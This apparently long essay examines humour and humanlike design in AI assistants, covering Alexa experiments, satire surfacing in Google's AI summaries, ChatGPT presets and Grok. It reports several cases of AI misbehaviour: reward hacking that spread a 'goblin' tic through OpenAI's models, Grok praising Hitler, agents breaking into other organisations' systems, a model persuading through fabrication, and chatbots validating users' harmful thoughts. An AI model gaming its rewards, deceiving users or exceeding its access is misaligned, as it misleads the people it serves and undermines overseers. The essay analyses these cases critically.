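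These questions aren't evidence that users think Alexa is a person. Someone who asks Alexa on a date may find the idea funny because it can't go. According to the superiority theory of humour, part of the fun is watching the assistant fail to understand. The same question could also be sincere, especially from a child or a lonely adult, and a transcript wouldn't show whether it was.

Shani and colleagues worried that a clever reply might spoil the user's fun. To test this, they invited 101 people to spend half an hour asking personal questions of either Alexa or a supposedly new assistant called Shirley. When a program detected a personal question to Shirley, it gave Alexa's scripted answer if there was one. Otherwise, a researcher secretly wrote the reply. For example, when someone asked whether Shirley was tired of the pandemic, it replied that computers can't get coronavirus, "Just the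 regular viruses."

People were more satisfied with Shirley, rating it 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.59 for Alexa (p = 0.007). They also tended to enjoy it more and be more willing to recommend it, though these differences narrowly missed significance. The benefit may not have come from humour. About half of Alexa's answers were automatic, and when it failed to understand, it often said something like "Sorry, I don't know that." Almost any relevant reply would have been an improvement, and the experiment did not include a version of Shirley that answered seriously.

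Many of Shirley's jokes relied on it being a computer. When asked whether it wanted children, it said it wanted "small I-robots". People evidently enjoyed this, and one said it felt like talking to a friend. An assistant can therefore join in a joke about being a person without claiming to be one.

Personal questions would be harder to detect in a real product. Shirley's program flagged 86 per cent of the personal questions, and 98 per cent of the questions it flagged were personal. But 94 per cent of the questions in the experiment were personal, because people had been told to ask them. The program therefore also flagged roughly a quarter of the other questions. In ordinary use, where personal questions are rare, most of the questions it flagged would not be personal. Some requests are ambiguous even to a person. For example, someone who asks "Do you have a wig?" could be joking or could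 want to buy one.

Whether a request is a joke also depends on what the product can do. Asking an assistant to make coffee was a joke until some assistants could control a coffee machine. Alexa+, which Amazon announced in February 2025, uses large language models and can compose replies to questions that nobody at Amazon anticipated, without a researcher behind the scenes. It still has to determine whether someone who orders a Ferrari is serious.

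### Satire mistaken for fact

When an assistant takes a joke literally, the risk is greater if the joke came from a source the user never sees than if the user made it, because the user may not know it was a joke. In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States, putting summaries written by a language model above the ordinary search results. Within days, users were sharing screenshots of summaries that recommended eating a small rock every day and adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice about rocks came from a satirical article in *The Onion*, and the advice about glue apparently came from an old joke on Reddit.

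Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the errors in a company blog post on 30 May 2024. Hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, so the system had little to use besides the satirical article. A geological software company had republished that article on its website, and the summary linked to that copy. She attributed the pizza advice to sarcastic or trolling content from discussion forums, which are otherwise a good source of first-hand advice.

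This explanation is plausible, since adults recognise irony partly by who is speaking. Readers of *The Onion* know that it publishes satire, but an *Onion* article on a geology company's website lacks that clue. The language model then removed the remaining clues by rewriting the comic article as a plain recommendation under Google's name.

Google said it had limited the use of satire and humour in the summaries, restricted the use of forum posts where they could give misleading advice, and improved its detection of nonsensical questions. Blocking *The Onion* itself is easy, but blocking every copy of its articles, or every sarcastic forum comment, requires detecting humour, which Google's system had failed to do in the first place.

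Reid also wrote that the summaries had broken Google's content policies on fewer than one in seven million distinct searches. That figure doesn't measure how often the summaries mistook jokes for facts, since a summary can be wrong without breaking a content policy. Screenshots don't show this either, because people share the funniest errors, and some of the screenshots were fake.

In 2025, Ben Black, a journalist in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, found Google's AI repeating one of his old April Fool's stories as fact. The story claimed that the town held a world record for its roundabouts. This joke is harder to detect than the one about eating rocks, because the claim isn't absurd and only the date and the author's habits showed that it was a joke.

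### Choosing a sarcastic ChatGPT

Some companies let users choose how much humour they want. ChatGPT's early presets included "Cynic" and "Nerd", and OpenAI added others, including "Quirky", in November 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). OpenAI promised the update would make ChatGPT "more enjoyable to talk to". Axios noted that users had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and rebelled when it changed.

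OpenAI says on its help page that the Quirky preset offers jokes and offbeat observations, and that the preset now called Cynical offers sarcasm and teasing. The settings affect only style and are not supposed to carry over into emails or code that the user requests. In the sample replies on the page, Cynical begins an explanation of photosynthesis by remarking that plants have learned to eat sunlight, "which is frankly showing off". Asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, it mocks the user's "strange little Wimbledon fantasy".

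The first joke makes fun of plants and the second makes fun of the user, a distinction mostly missing from the laboratory experiments. A sarcastic preset may produce either kind. People who choose it have at least agreed to be teased, unlike those randomly assigned the aggressive film chatbot.

ChatGPT's personality settings change how it writes. A journalist who spent a weekend with them for TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* found that the effect was immediate and that the chatbot could sound like anything from a human resources department to an overdramatic friend. This does not show whether the settings make people more satisfied.

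That question would be hard to answer from OpenAI's usage records, however detailed. People who use Cynical might rate their conversations higher than people who use the default simply because they already like sarcasm. Those who tried it and hated it will have switched back, so their ratings count towards another preset. Longer conversations would be just as hard to interpret, since a user may stay because she is amused or because the jokes made the answer hard to find. OpenAI could get a clearer result by suggesting the preset to a random half of its new users and comparing everyone in both halves, including those who declined.

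Appearance, as well as jokes, can make a product seem friendly. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents with emoji-like faces. Wright (2026), in *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid of Its AI*, interprets the cute design as an attempt to repair the company's reputation after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. This is a journalist's interpretation of OpenAI's motives, but it is a reason to ask whether users can learn anything about an agent's safety from its friendly manner.

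### How ChatGPT came to talk about goblins

One of ChatGPT's presets had an unintended effect. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. OpenAI wasn't especially worried at first, because a single "little goblin" could be charming.

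With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the word "goblin" appeared much more often. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users were by then complaining that it turned up in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that the goblins were concentrated among users of the Nerdy preset. In the published part of that preset's instructions, which doesn't mention goblins, OpenAI told the model to be an enthusiastic and playful mentor who loves science and critical thinking, to puncture pretension with playful language, and to enjoy the strangeness of the world without taking itself too seriously.

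Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response in any other style:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

This ratio alone doesn't prove that the preset was responsible, because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI found better evidence in its training records. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, an automatic system scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. One of the scores was meant to reward answers that suited the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared this score for answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, answers with either word scored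 higher on average.

If goblins had no effect on the score, we would expect a figure of about 50 per cent. The 76.2 per cent figure shows how widespread the preference was, but not how strong. Even a slight preference can matter when training applies it repeatedly.

Goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy instructions, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers with them. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in each. As a hypothetical example, if mentions rose from 1 to 3 per cent of Nerdy answers, they might rise from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent of the rest. Most mentions would still be in Nerdy answers, but the rate would have tripled in both. Training adjusts the same internal numbers that the model uses for all its answers, so a habit it learns in one setting can appear in others.

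OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop then made the habit stronger:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of those answers as examples for further training.
5. The model learns from the examples and mentions goblins more readily still.

Later events fit this account. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy preset, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 and found that many contained the two words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant. OpenAI does not report training an otherwise identical model without the Nerdy reward, which would have tested the explanation directly.

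OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy preset in March 2026, after which mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports. Users found the instruction in the published code, where it appeared twice. OpenAI later gave users a command to remove it.

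An instruction not to mention goblins leaves the model's tendency to do so in place and doesn't prevent the next verbal tic. Removing the reward deals with the cause, but only once somebody has noticed the problem. A score for playfulness can end up rewarding a sign of playfulness instead, as Larson found when his model's humour score rose with every "Haha!" And if each answer is scored separately, the score can't reflect that a metaphor has become stale because the model has used it thousands of times.

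The tic also appeared on OpenAI's public help page, where the Friendly style's sample reply about the tennis-playing raccoon calls it a "fuzzy chaos gremlin". One example proves little, especially when the user has asked about a raccoon, but the phrase is the kind OpenAI was searching for.

OpenAI's account is unusually detailed, but the seriousness of the problem is still hard to judge from outside because the company published percentage increases and shares, not how many responses in a thousand contained a goblin. Its first explanation for withdrawing Nerdy was much less informative. OpenAI wrote in the release note, of which Devicebase keeps a copy, that the change would "simplify options and improve response quality". That may well have been true, but the note didn't mention that a reward for playfulness had affected the whole model.

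### Grok's rebellious streak

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made sarcasm part of its product, whereas OpenAI offered it as an option. When xAI announced its chatbot Grok in November 2023, it said Grok would be witty and rebellious and told people who hate humour not to use it. Early users could choose between a fun mode and a regular mode. xAI later dropped the fun mode but kept promoting Grok as less restrained than its competitors.

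In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on the social network X. xAI deleted posts and apologised. It blamed a change to the software around the model that had restored some old instructions and been active for about 16 hours. xAI said its tests pointed to three of these instructions: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human.

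A good comic partner often copies the other person's tone. When Ben answers Anna's "Lovely weather" with "Yes, I'm so glad we came," he copies her tone, but both know what they really think of the rain. A chatbot that copies the tone of a bigoted post can produce the same words as a bigot. Strangers who read the reply lack the shared knowledge they would need to recognise it as a joke, and it may not be one. Nothing in xAI's explanation suggests that Grok was being ironic.

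The episode is weak evidence against humour itself, because the instructions encouraged provocation as well as a human manner. xAI identified the instructions but gave no figures from its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much each instruction contributed or whether Grok would have behaved differently if told only to be funny.

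## Arguments for and against making agents seem human

Failures such as Grok's show how a joking agent can go wrong, but supporters of humour can reply that better engineering would prevent them. Their case for building humour in has four premises:

1. Humour makes an agent seem more human.
2. Seeming human helps the people who use it.
3. The help outweighs the harm.
4. The design doesn't wrongfully deceive anyone.

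Designers have a good reason to make their agents funny if all four hold. Even if one fails, they may have another reason, because a joke can make a dull task pleasant or a correction easier to accept without making the agent seem more human.

### Does humour make agents seem more human?

In some experiments, puns made one early chatbot seem more human, and jokes did the same for customer service chatbots. But friendly jokes did not measurably increase GPT-4o's social presence, possibly because it was already high. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, which had been told not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, 68 per cent rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike.

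The researchers also asked what made the chatbot seem human or not. People most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32 per cent), how well it understood their point of view (24 per cent), the speed of its replies (22.5 per cent) and its authenticity (18 per cent). A well-timed joke might improve the flow and show that the agent has understood, while a forced one could make it seem less authentic.

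A defender of the first premise can therefore claim only that some jokes make some agents seem more human.

### Does seeming human help users?

In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) describe benefits of agents that communicate as well as people do. Such agents could explain legal or medical information at a level each person understands, question students as a good tutor would, and talk people out of conspiracy theories. Karami and colleagues add that humanlike agents may be easier for children, older adults and disabled people to use.

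Most of these benefits come from what the agent can do with language. A clear explanation of a tenancy agreement is just as useful to a tenant who thinks of the chatbot as a search engine. So the evidence that fluent agents are useful supports the second premise less than it first appears to.

Much of the benefit of companionship is the feeling of being with somebody. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026) lists experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, partly because people felt heard. *The Role of Humanization and Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), which counts humour among the human traits that designers imitate, suggests that a bond with a chatbot could make therapy for depression more effective and keep people from dropping out.

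Some of this benefit may depend on people mistaking the AI for a human. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 492 people got to know an online partner through a series of questions. In emotionally engaging conversations, the AI created more closeness than human partners did when people thought it was human, but not when it was labelled as an AI. Closeness with a labelled AI can still help someone who has nobody to talk to, even if a sympathetic stranger would do better.

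### Humanlikeness as a setting

In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have focused too much on the risks of humanlike design and too little on when it works. They treat humanlikeness as something designers can adjust using four kinds of cue.

| Kind of cue | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | A standard avatar | A realistic face modelled on a known person |
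| Linguistic | Saying "I" or "please" | Managing the turns of a long conversation |
| Behavioural | Planning a task online | Gesturing and handling objects |
| Cognitive | A token expression of doubt | Seeming to monitor and adjust its own thinking |

They represent the combined strength of these cues by a single quantity, *α*, and advise designers to match it to what the system can do. A simple booking system, for example, shouldn't talk like a travel agent with thirty years' experience. They want users to have an accurate idea of the system, which may mean making it seem less human.

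This advice is sensible but hard to apply to humour, because a model's competence varies from task to task. A pun in a message about vaccines may show real skill with words, and a user could take it as a sign of skill in medicine. No single value of *α* is right for a model that is good with words but poor at medicine.

Designers also need to know what goal they are tuning an agent for. Xiao and colleagues recognise that designers and users each have their own purposes, and these can conflict. If a joke keeps a user chatting for ten extra minutes, a company that measures engagement will count it as a success, but the user may have wanted to stop earlier.

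The kind of humanlikeness may matter more than the amount. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 ethical studies of chatbots from the era of large language models. It concluded that simple features that make an agent easier to use may be acceptable, while features that suggest expertise, empathy or a role such as friend or therapist are much harder to justify. On this view, a pun about trains is easier to justify than an affectionate joke about how well the agent knows its user, even if both make the agent seem equally human.

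### Jokes and misplaced trust

Users misplace their trust when they rely on an agent more than its performance warrants. A joke is no evidence that an agent is accurate or secure, so any trust it creates is unfounded. That trust could still happen to help someone who is too suspicious of a reliable agent.

KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes a University of Kansas survey of 277 people who used voice assistants. Those who found their assistant more humanlike tended to enjoy it more, and those who enjoyed it more tended to see less security risk and to be less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike qualities were linked to lower perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, not directly, and the link was stronger when people felt more comfortable. Andrew Chen, one of the researchers, said that users who feel comfortable with a system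 "kind of forget about" judging the technology behind it.

A good joke is enjoyable, so it could have the same effect. But the survey can't show what causes what. People may enjoy their assistants more because they worry little about security, and anyone worried enough to have stopped using one was not in the sample. The study also measured how risky the assistants seemed, not how secure they were or what people told them.

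Experiments show mixed effects on trust. In the second part of the *Humanlike AI Design* research, which covered six countries, a more humanlike chatbot design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. The researchers measured trust partly with a game played for real rewards, so the result doesn't rest only on what people said. When a machine joked during a factual conversation about supplements, German viewers trusted it less, at least briefly. Critics who say that humanlike design always creates too much trust are therefore overgeneralising, as are supporters who say that it always helps.

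Peter and colleagues worry about what companies could do with the trust that does arise. People tell chatbots highly personal things, and chatbots are persuasive. Peter and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which its Claude 3 model was most persuasive when it was allowed to make things up. A trusted companion could casually recommend a product, and its user might not recognise this as advertising. An agent that had just made the user laugh might be especially good at this, although the experiments on humour have not tested it.

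### When a user becomes attached

*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) cites interviews with people who felt close to their voice assistants, partly because the assistants could chat, return their jokes and offer comforting advice. These people were reluctant to replace their assistant with an equally capable one, which the paper takes as a sign of emotional dependence.

A user's reluctance to give up a humorous assistant may only be a preference. If she enjoys its jokes, a humourless replacement with the same abilities is worse for her, and she has a good reason to refuse it. Dependence is more clearly harmful when someone wants to use an agent less but can't, or sees her friends less because of it. According to *Tool or Companion?* (2026), some users of conversational AI have become emotionally dependent, and some have had worsening symptoms or harmed themselves. These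 reports concern the whole experience of talking to an apparently caring agent, so they don't show how much humour contributes.

### Mistaking a chatbot for a friend

A small mistake about an agent can lead to a larger one. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who gets a correct answer about whether ants and termites are closely related. She concludes that the system understood the question, then that it understands insects as an entomologist does, and she may end up treating it as an entomologist. The paper calls this a social misattribution, which means giving an agent a social role that requires abilities it lacks, because the conversation has made it seem to have them.

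The same thing happens between people. In another of their examples, a popular entomology teacher has to teach the history of music after a summer's reading. His students know he plays the clarinet as an amateur. He keeps up the illusion of expertise through a confident manner and vague but credible answers.

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini include humour and sarcasm among the cues that help to establish a role. Teasing is common among friends, so a teasing chatbot may come to seem like a friend, and people expect friends to be loyal and discreet. A user may then take a shopping assistant's advice about mattresses as a friend's advice, or tell it something she wouldn't type into a form.

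Some researchers hope that users can avoid attributing abilities to a chatbot that it lacks by thinking of it as an actor playing a character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who developed this idea in 2023, called it an antidote to anthropomorphism. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini disagree, because they think the role-play itself leads users to make this mistake. In their view, users first talk as if the system had an ability, then act as if it did, and finally believe that it does.

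Both sides could be right about different users. Users absorbed in a conversation may be less likely to keep the chatbot and its persona apart, just as a theatregoer absorbed in the story may lose sight of the difference between actor and character. Researchers could test this by telling half the users of a joking chatbot to think of it as an actor, then checking whether that half relied less on its bad advice.

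### Weighing help against harm

Nobody has good enough figures to settle the third premise. Only six of the 22 studies in the review by Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues were empirical, and most authors paid more attention to risks than to benefits. The reviewers also left out commentary articles and did not judge the quality of the studies, so their review is better evidence of what ethicists worry about than of how often the harms occur.

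Even with better figures, a moral question would remain, because some people would gain and others would lose. Suppose jokes make conversations slightly more pleasant for a million users but lead a hundred lonely ones to withdraw from their friends. The total pleasure might be larger than the total harm, yet many people would think it wrong to harm a few users in this way to give many a small pleasure. A company can partly avoid this choice by withholding the jokes from the hundred, but only if it knows who they are.

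### Is anyone wrongfully deceived?

People who know they are talking to software can still wrongly believe that it likes them, or that it would take their side against the company that runs it. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, argues that companies can deceive users without tricking them into thinking that an AI system is a real person.

Ethicists disagree about whether making an agent seem human is deception. One argument in the review by Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues is that deception requires an intention to mislead, which a developer who only wanted a pleasant chatbot may not have. On this view, the problem is users' false beliefs, because people who misunderstand a system are less able to make their own decisions about it. A designer with good intentions would therefore still bear some responsibility for those beliefs.

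Other designs are plainly dishonest. Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, classify types of dishonest anthropomorphism, which is humanlike design that exploits people's social responses or misleads them about what the system is. A clear case would be a robot that turned its eyes away while a hidden camera kept recording. A chatbot could similarly mislead users by joking about its terrible memory while its maker stored every message. The joke would be dishonest even if everybody knew the chatbot was a machine.

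Defenders of humanlike design can reply that people enjoy illusions they know to be illusions. Audiences cry over characters in films, for example, and don't consider the films deceptive. Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, whose work the review covers, accept that an illusion can be harmless if users know about it and take part willingly, as they might for entertainment. They object when a company blurs the boundary between fiction and reality to exploit people.

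This defence assumes that users can keep the pretence separate from their beliefs. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) argues that people may know a system has no mind and still experience it as having intentions. Human perception was shaped in environments where signs of agency reliably came from living creatures, so this response is normal, and more information may not remove it.

The ten-country study gives this only weak support. The researchers told people that they were talking to a chatbot, and 75 per cent still rated it as conscious. But when people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. Somebody might tick "conscious" to mean that the chatbot paid attention, so the rating is poor evidence of what people believed about its inner life.

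Designers can ask whether a particular joke would still work on someone who fully understood what the agent was. A pun would, and so would the remark by Amazon's experimental assistant Shirley that it wanted "small I-robots" instead of children. "I was starting to think you'd found another chatbot" is harder to judge. Most people would enjoy the absurdity, but a lonely user might be touched because she half believes it. The fourth premise therefore can't be true or false of humour in general.

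### Suleyman's case against AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is less worried about machines passing as human than about machines seeming to have an inner life. Suleyman (2025), in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers could build an AI that convincingly imitates consciousness within two or three years, mostly with existing technology.
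2. Nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, so some people would believe the imitation, and others could not easily prove them wrong.
3. Believers would campaign for the AI's rights, which would divide society and distract it from the welfare of people and animals.
4. Such an AI will exist only if somebody chooses to build it, so the industry should agree not to.

Suleyman's list of ingredients for an AI that seems conscious includes fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims of experience, apparent desires and the freedom to pursue its own goals. He thinks many of these are useful and does not want bland machines. His slogan is "Personality without personhood". An assistant that followed it could presumably make puns, but shouldn't joke about dreading being switched off. Suleyman also wants designers to add moments that break the illusion and remind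 users of the system's limits.

Suleyman (2026) has since hardened his position. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, he calls AIs "internally hollow" and criticises Anthropic, which states in the training document for its Claude models that it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally). He fears that a model trained to believe it may have rights will act as if it has them, and that people may be unable to control it.

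Suleyman quotes the opposing view, that the question of AI consciousness is open enough to call for caution. His own argument gives this view some support. If nobody can observe consciousness in another being, and the science of detecting it in machines has barely begun, a lack of evidence is a weak reason to be certain that it is absent. Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* that Suleyman would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious. But a developer who trained away every sign of consciousness would also leave fewer places to look for that evidence. Suleyman could answer that a model trained on human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any, so such talk is very weak evidence.

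Developers probably also can't avoid the illusion just by choosing not to build it. Akbulut and colleagues point out that humanlike features can appear without anybody intending them, because models learn from text in which people describe their own lives. Suleyman's claim is more plausible for a system that combines memory, apparent desires and independence than for a stray remark about being tired.

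His argument therefore counts against jokes that suggest the agent suffers, longs for something or fears its end, but hardly against humour in general. A joke about being software, like Shirley's, can even provide the interruption he wants.

### Can a machine be ironic?

According to each of the main theories of irony, a speaker must have an attitude to be ironic. If a chatbot has no attitudes, its "Lovely weather" during a storm has only the form of irony.

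One reply is that a chatbot only needs to perform irony, since an actor can deliver a scornful line without feeling scorn and the audience still hears irony. But the irony belongs to the character, and somebody, usually the playwright, meant the audience to recognise it. When a company's writer scripts "Lovely weather" for a chatbot to display whenever a flight is late, the writer supplies that intention. When a language model composes the line itself, no person has the storm or the passenger in mind. Shanahan and colleagues compare such a model to a performer in improvised theatre, which fits the way it makes up its lines, but a human improviser has her own intentions.

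Someone who accepts Dennett's account of belief has a different reply. Suppose the passenger asks what is so lovely about the weather, and the chatbot explains that the forecast had promised sun. Suppose it also drops the joke when she says she is missing a funeral. If we can reliably predict what it will write by assuming it has a low opinion of the forecast, then on Dennett's view it has that opinion in the only sense that matters. Critics will say that the chatbot still feels no contempt for the forecast.

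Users usually don't need to know whether a chatbot holds the attitude its irony expresses. A passenger who gets its joke about a forecaster has understood the remark correctly, even if nobody felt any scorn for the forecaster. The question matters more when the attitude is towards the passenger herself, because she may act on a belief that the chatbot is fond of her or despises her.

### Irony and the duty to be honest

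An ironic speaker isn't lying, but an assistant's duty of honesty plausibly also includes avoiding leaving people with false beliefs that it could easily have prevented.

By this standard, irony is safe when the hearer can already see the truth. Saying "lovely weather" to someone standing in the rain doesn't mislead them. Saying it to a traveller who has asked about the weather in a city she is about to visit is risky, because she can't see the weather there. An assistant's users are often in the traveller's position, since they ask about things they don't know.

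Irony also carries more risk when an agent has many users. A person who makes an ironic remark to a friend can see a puzzled face and explain. Suppose a weather app sends "Perfect day for a barbecue!" to 500,000 people before a storm, and 98 per cent get the joke. The other 10,000 have a false forecast from a source they trusted, and the app can't see their reactions and correct the mistake. A human comedian with an audience that large is less likely to mislead people, because they came for comedy.

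An honest assistant can still be ironic about a fact it has also stated plainly, as in "Heavy rain from noon. Perfect day for a barbecue!" This is less elegant than irony alone, but a reader who misses the irony will probably be confused rather than misled.

### Who answers for a cruel joke?

A person who makes a cruel joke may lose friends and face demands for an apology, but a chatbot can produce an apology without anybody accepting responsibility. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes how major news organisations mistook a chatbot's output for a real apology in January 2026. After Grok generated a sexualised image of children, they reported that it had apologised and that its maker, xAI, was fixing its safeguards. In fact, a user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology", and xAI itself had sent Reuters the stock reply "legacy media lies."

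Grok could not have investigated what went wrong or promised to prevent it from happening again. A chatbot that follows an insult with "Sorry, that was out of line" can't do these things either, though its apology may comfort the user. If the company never hears about the insult, the apology may do harm by persuading the user that she doesn't need to complain.

Responsibility has to fall on people and companies, in proportion to what each did. Suppose a clothes shop's chatbot mocks a customer's weight. If the shop told it to tease people about their measurements, the shop is mainly to blame. If the shop asked only for a friendly tone, more of the blame belongs to the developer whose model responded to that instruction with mockery. A customer who asked the chatbot to make fun of her accepted some risk, though perhaps not the risk of jokes about her weight. If a teenager has a chatbot write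 jokes about a classmate, who never agreed to them, and then posts them, he is responsible for what he posted.

People who make cruel jokes often say they were only joking. The excuse appeals to their intentions, and friends decide whether to accept it based on what they know of the speaker. A company can't easily make this excuse for a chatbot. If the chatbot has no intentions, no playful intention can excuse its insult, though the company can also say that the chatbot didn't mean to hurt anybody. The company would then be judged on whether it could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

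Calling a product witty or rebellious does little to change this, because the label warns people who choose to use the product but not the people it jokes about.

### Stereotypes and missed jokes

Many jokes depend on a stereotype the audience already knows. A comedian who jokes about her own community can draw on shared experience, and her listeners can tell she isn't attacking it. A chatbot belongs to no community, so it lacks that defence when it repeats the same joke. It may also tell the joke to far more people than any comedian could.

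A comic persona can be a stereotype even if none of its jokes target a group. Seekins, in *'Mirages of humanity'*, summarises a 2023 paper by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues on the social effects of humanlike dialogue systems. They argue that giving a machine a gender, even indirectly, can reinforce ideas about how women and men behave, and that systems with subservient roles have attracted verbal abuse. A feminine assistant that laughs off insults with a flirtatious joke would combine these problems. They also warn that language technology has centred on the English of white, affluent Americans, so other speakers may have to change how they talk. An assistant that used another dialect only when joking would be worse than one that never used it.

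Some users may not recognise that the agent is joking. Someone reading in a second language may understand every word of "Great, another form to fill in" and miss the tone. Children often confuse irony with lying. Some autistic people also find irony difficult, though many use it well, so a company shouldn't guess a person's sense of humour from a diagnosis. The review by Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues found concerns that humanlike design can disadvantage neurodivergent people when designers treat one style of conversation as normal.

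Irony puts users who have trouble recognising it at a disadvantage. Fluent readers get the joke and the information, while these users may miss both, perhaps without realising it. They may also find it humiliating to keep asking whether something was a joke. This is a stronger objection to irony in a tax office's chatbot, which everyone may have to use, than in an entertainment app that people can ignore.

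### Users in distress

People in distress often joke about it. A user who writes "guess I'll just live in my car now, lol" may be complaining about a late train or may have lost her home. If she has lost her home, an agent that jokes back can seem dismissive, but a grave response to a late train will seem absurd. *Tool or Companion?* also warns that agents tend to validate whatever users tell them and can reinforce harmful thoughts. An agent that answers a user's joke about being worthless with a funnier one would in effect be agreeing with the user.

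A simple calculation shows how cautious an agent should be. Let *p* be the probability that the user is in serious distress, *g* the benefit of a joke to someone who isn't, and *h* the harm to someone who is. The joke is worth making only if

(1 − *p*)*g* > *ph*, or equivalently *p* < *g* / (*g* + *h*).

If a joke would harm someone in serious distress a thousand times as much as it would benefit anyone else, the agent should joke only when the chance of such distress is below about 0.1 per cent. Suppose one in 500 people who send a certain kind of message is in serious distress. The agent should then not joke in reply, even though the other 499 might have enjoyed it. The figures are invented, but they show why an agent can be right to stay serious with people who are almost certainly fine.

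The calculation leaves out people who would find humour comforting. Someone with a long illness may be tired of being spoken to solemnly and want to laugh about the hospital food. A friend can usually tell when this is the case, and can recover from a misjudged joke. A chatbot has less information about the user, so it does better to let the user joke first and then follow cautiously.

Akbulut and colleagues cite research suggesting that humanlike robots in healthcare can make patients feel ashamed and reluctant to share important information. A patient may find it easier to describe an embarrassing symptom to something that plainly won't judge her, and an assistant known for teasing loses that advantage. On the other hand, a patient who feels at ease with a chatbot may come to believe that it cares about her. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (2025)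 warns that this belief can lead to a strong attachment, followed by disillusionment when she realises what the chatbot is.

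## Design choices and the rules that limit them

A designer can accept many of these objections and still want some humour in an agent, because "designing humour in" covers four separate choices:

- **Recognising irony:** the agent works out what users mean when they joke or are sarcastic, but its own replies can stay entirely serious.
- **Joking on request:** the agent writes a limerick or teases the user, but only when she asks for it.
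- **Joking unprompted:** the agent adds jokes to its answers when nobody has asked for any.
- **Keeping a comic personality:** the agent has the same sense of humour in every conversation, perhaps with running jokes.

A user who asks for a joke expects one, so she is unlikely to mistake it for a fact or an error. A user who gets an unprompted joke has no such warning. A lasting comic personality adds a risk of attachment, because people normally share running jokes with friends. Recognising irony carries none of these risks, although a program can get it wrong.

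### The case for recognition

Veale argues that the strongest case is for recognising irony. He compares its effect on sentiment analysis (software that classifies text as positive or negative) to a magnet's effect on a compass. For instance, a company that wants to learn from its online reviews has to know whether the praise in them is sincere.

His argument is persuasive, because users will joke and be ironic even if a company builds an agent that never jokes.

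Veale also describes uses for humour recognition when the user is writing to somebody else. An email program could recognise when an oddity is deliberate and leave it uncorrected. It could also warn the user that a message gives readers too little context to get the joke, that the recipient never jokes in emails, or that the message is going to a large mailing list, where somebody may well take offence. Veale mentions that clever tweets sent in the middle of the night have ruined careers.

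Such warnings could become annoying, and checking whether a recipient ever jokes means analysing that person's emails too. The program also shouldn't overrule the writer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar case from OpenAI's latest guidance for its models, in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention that risk, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she will want later as a decision she has already made.

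### One sarcastic complaint

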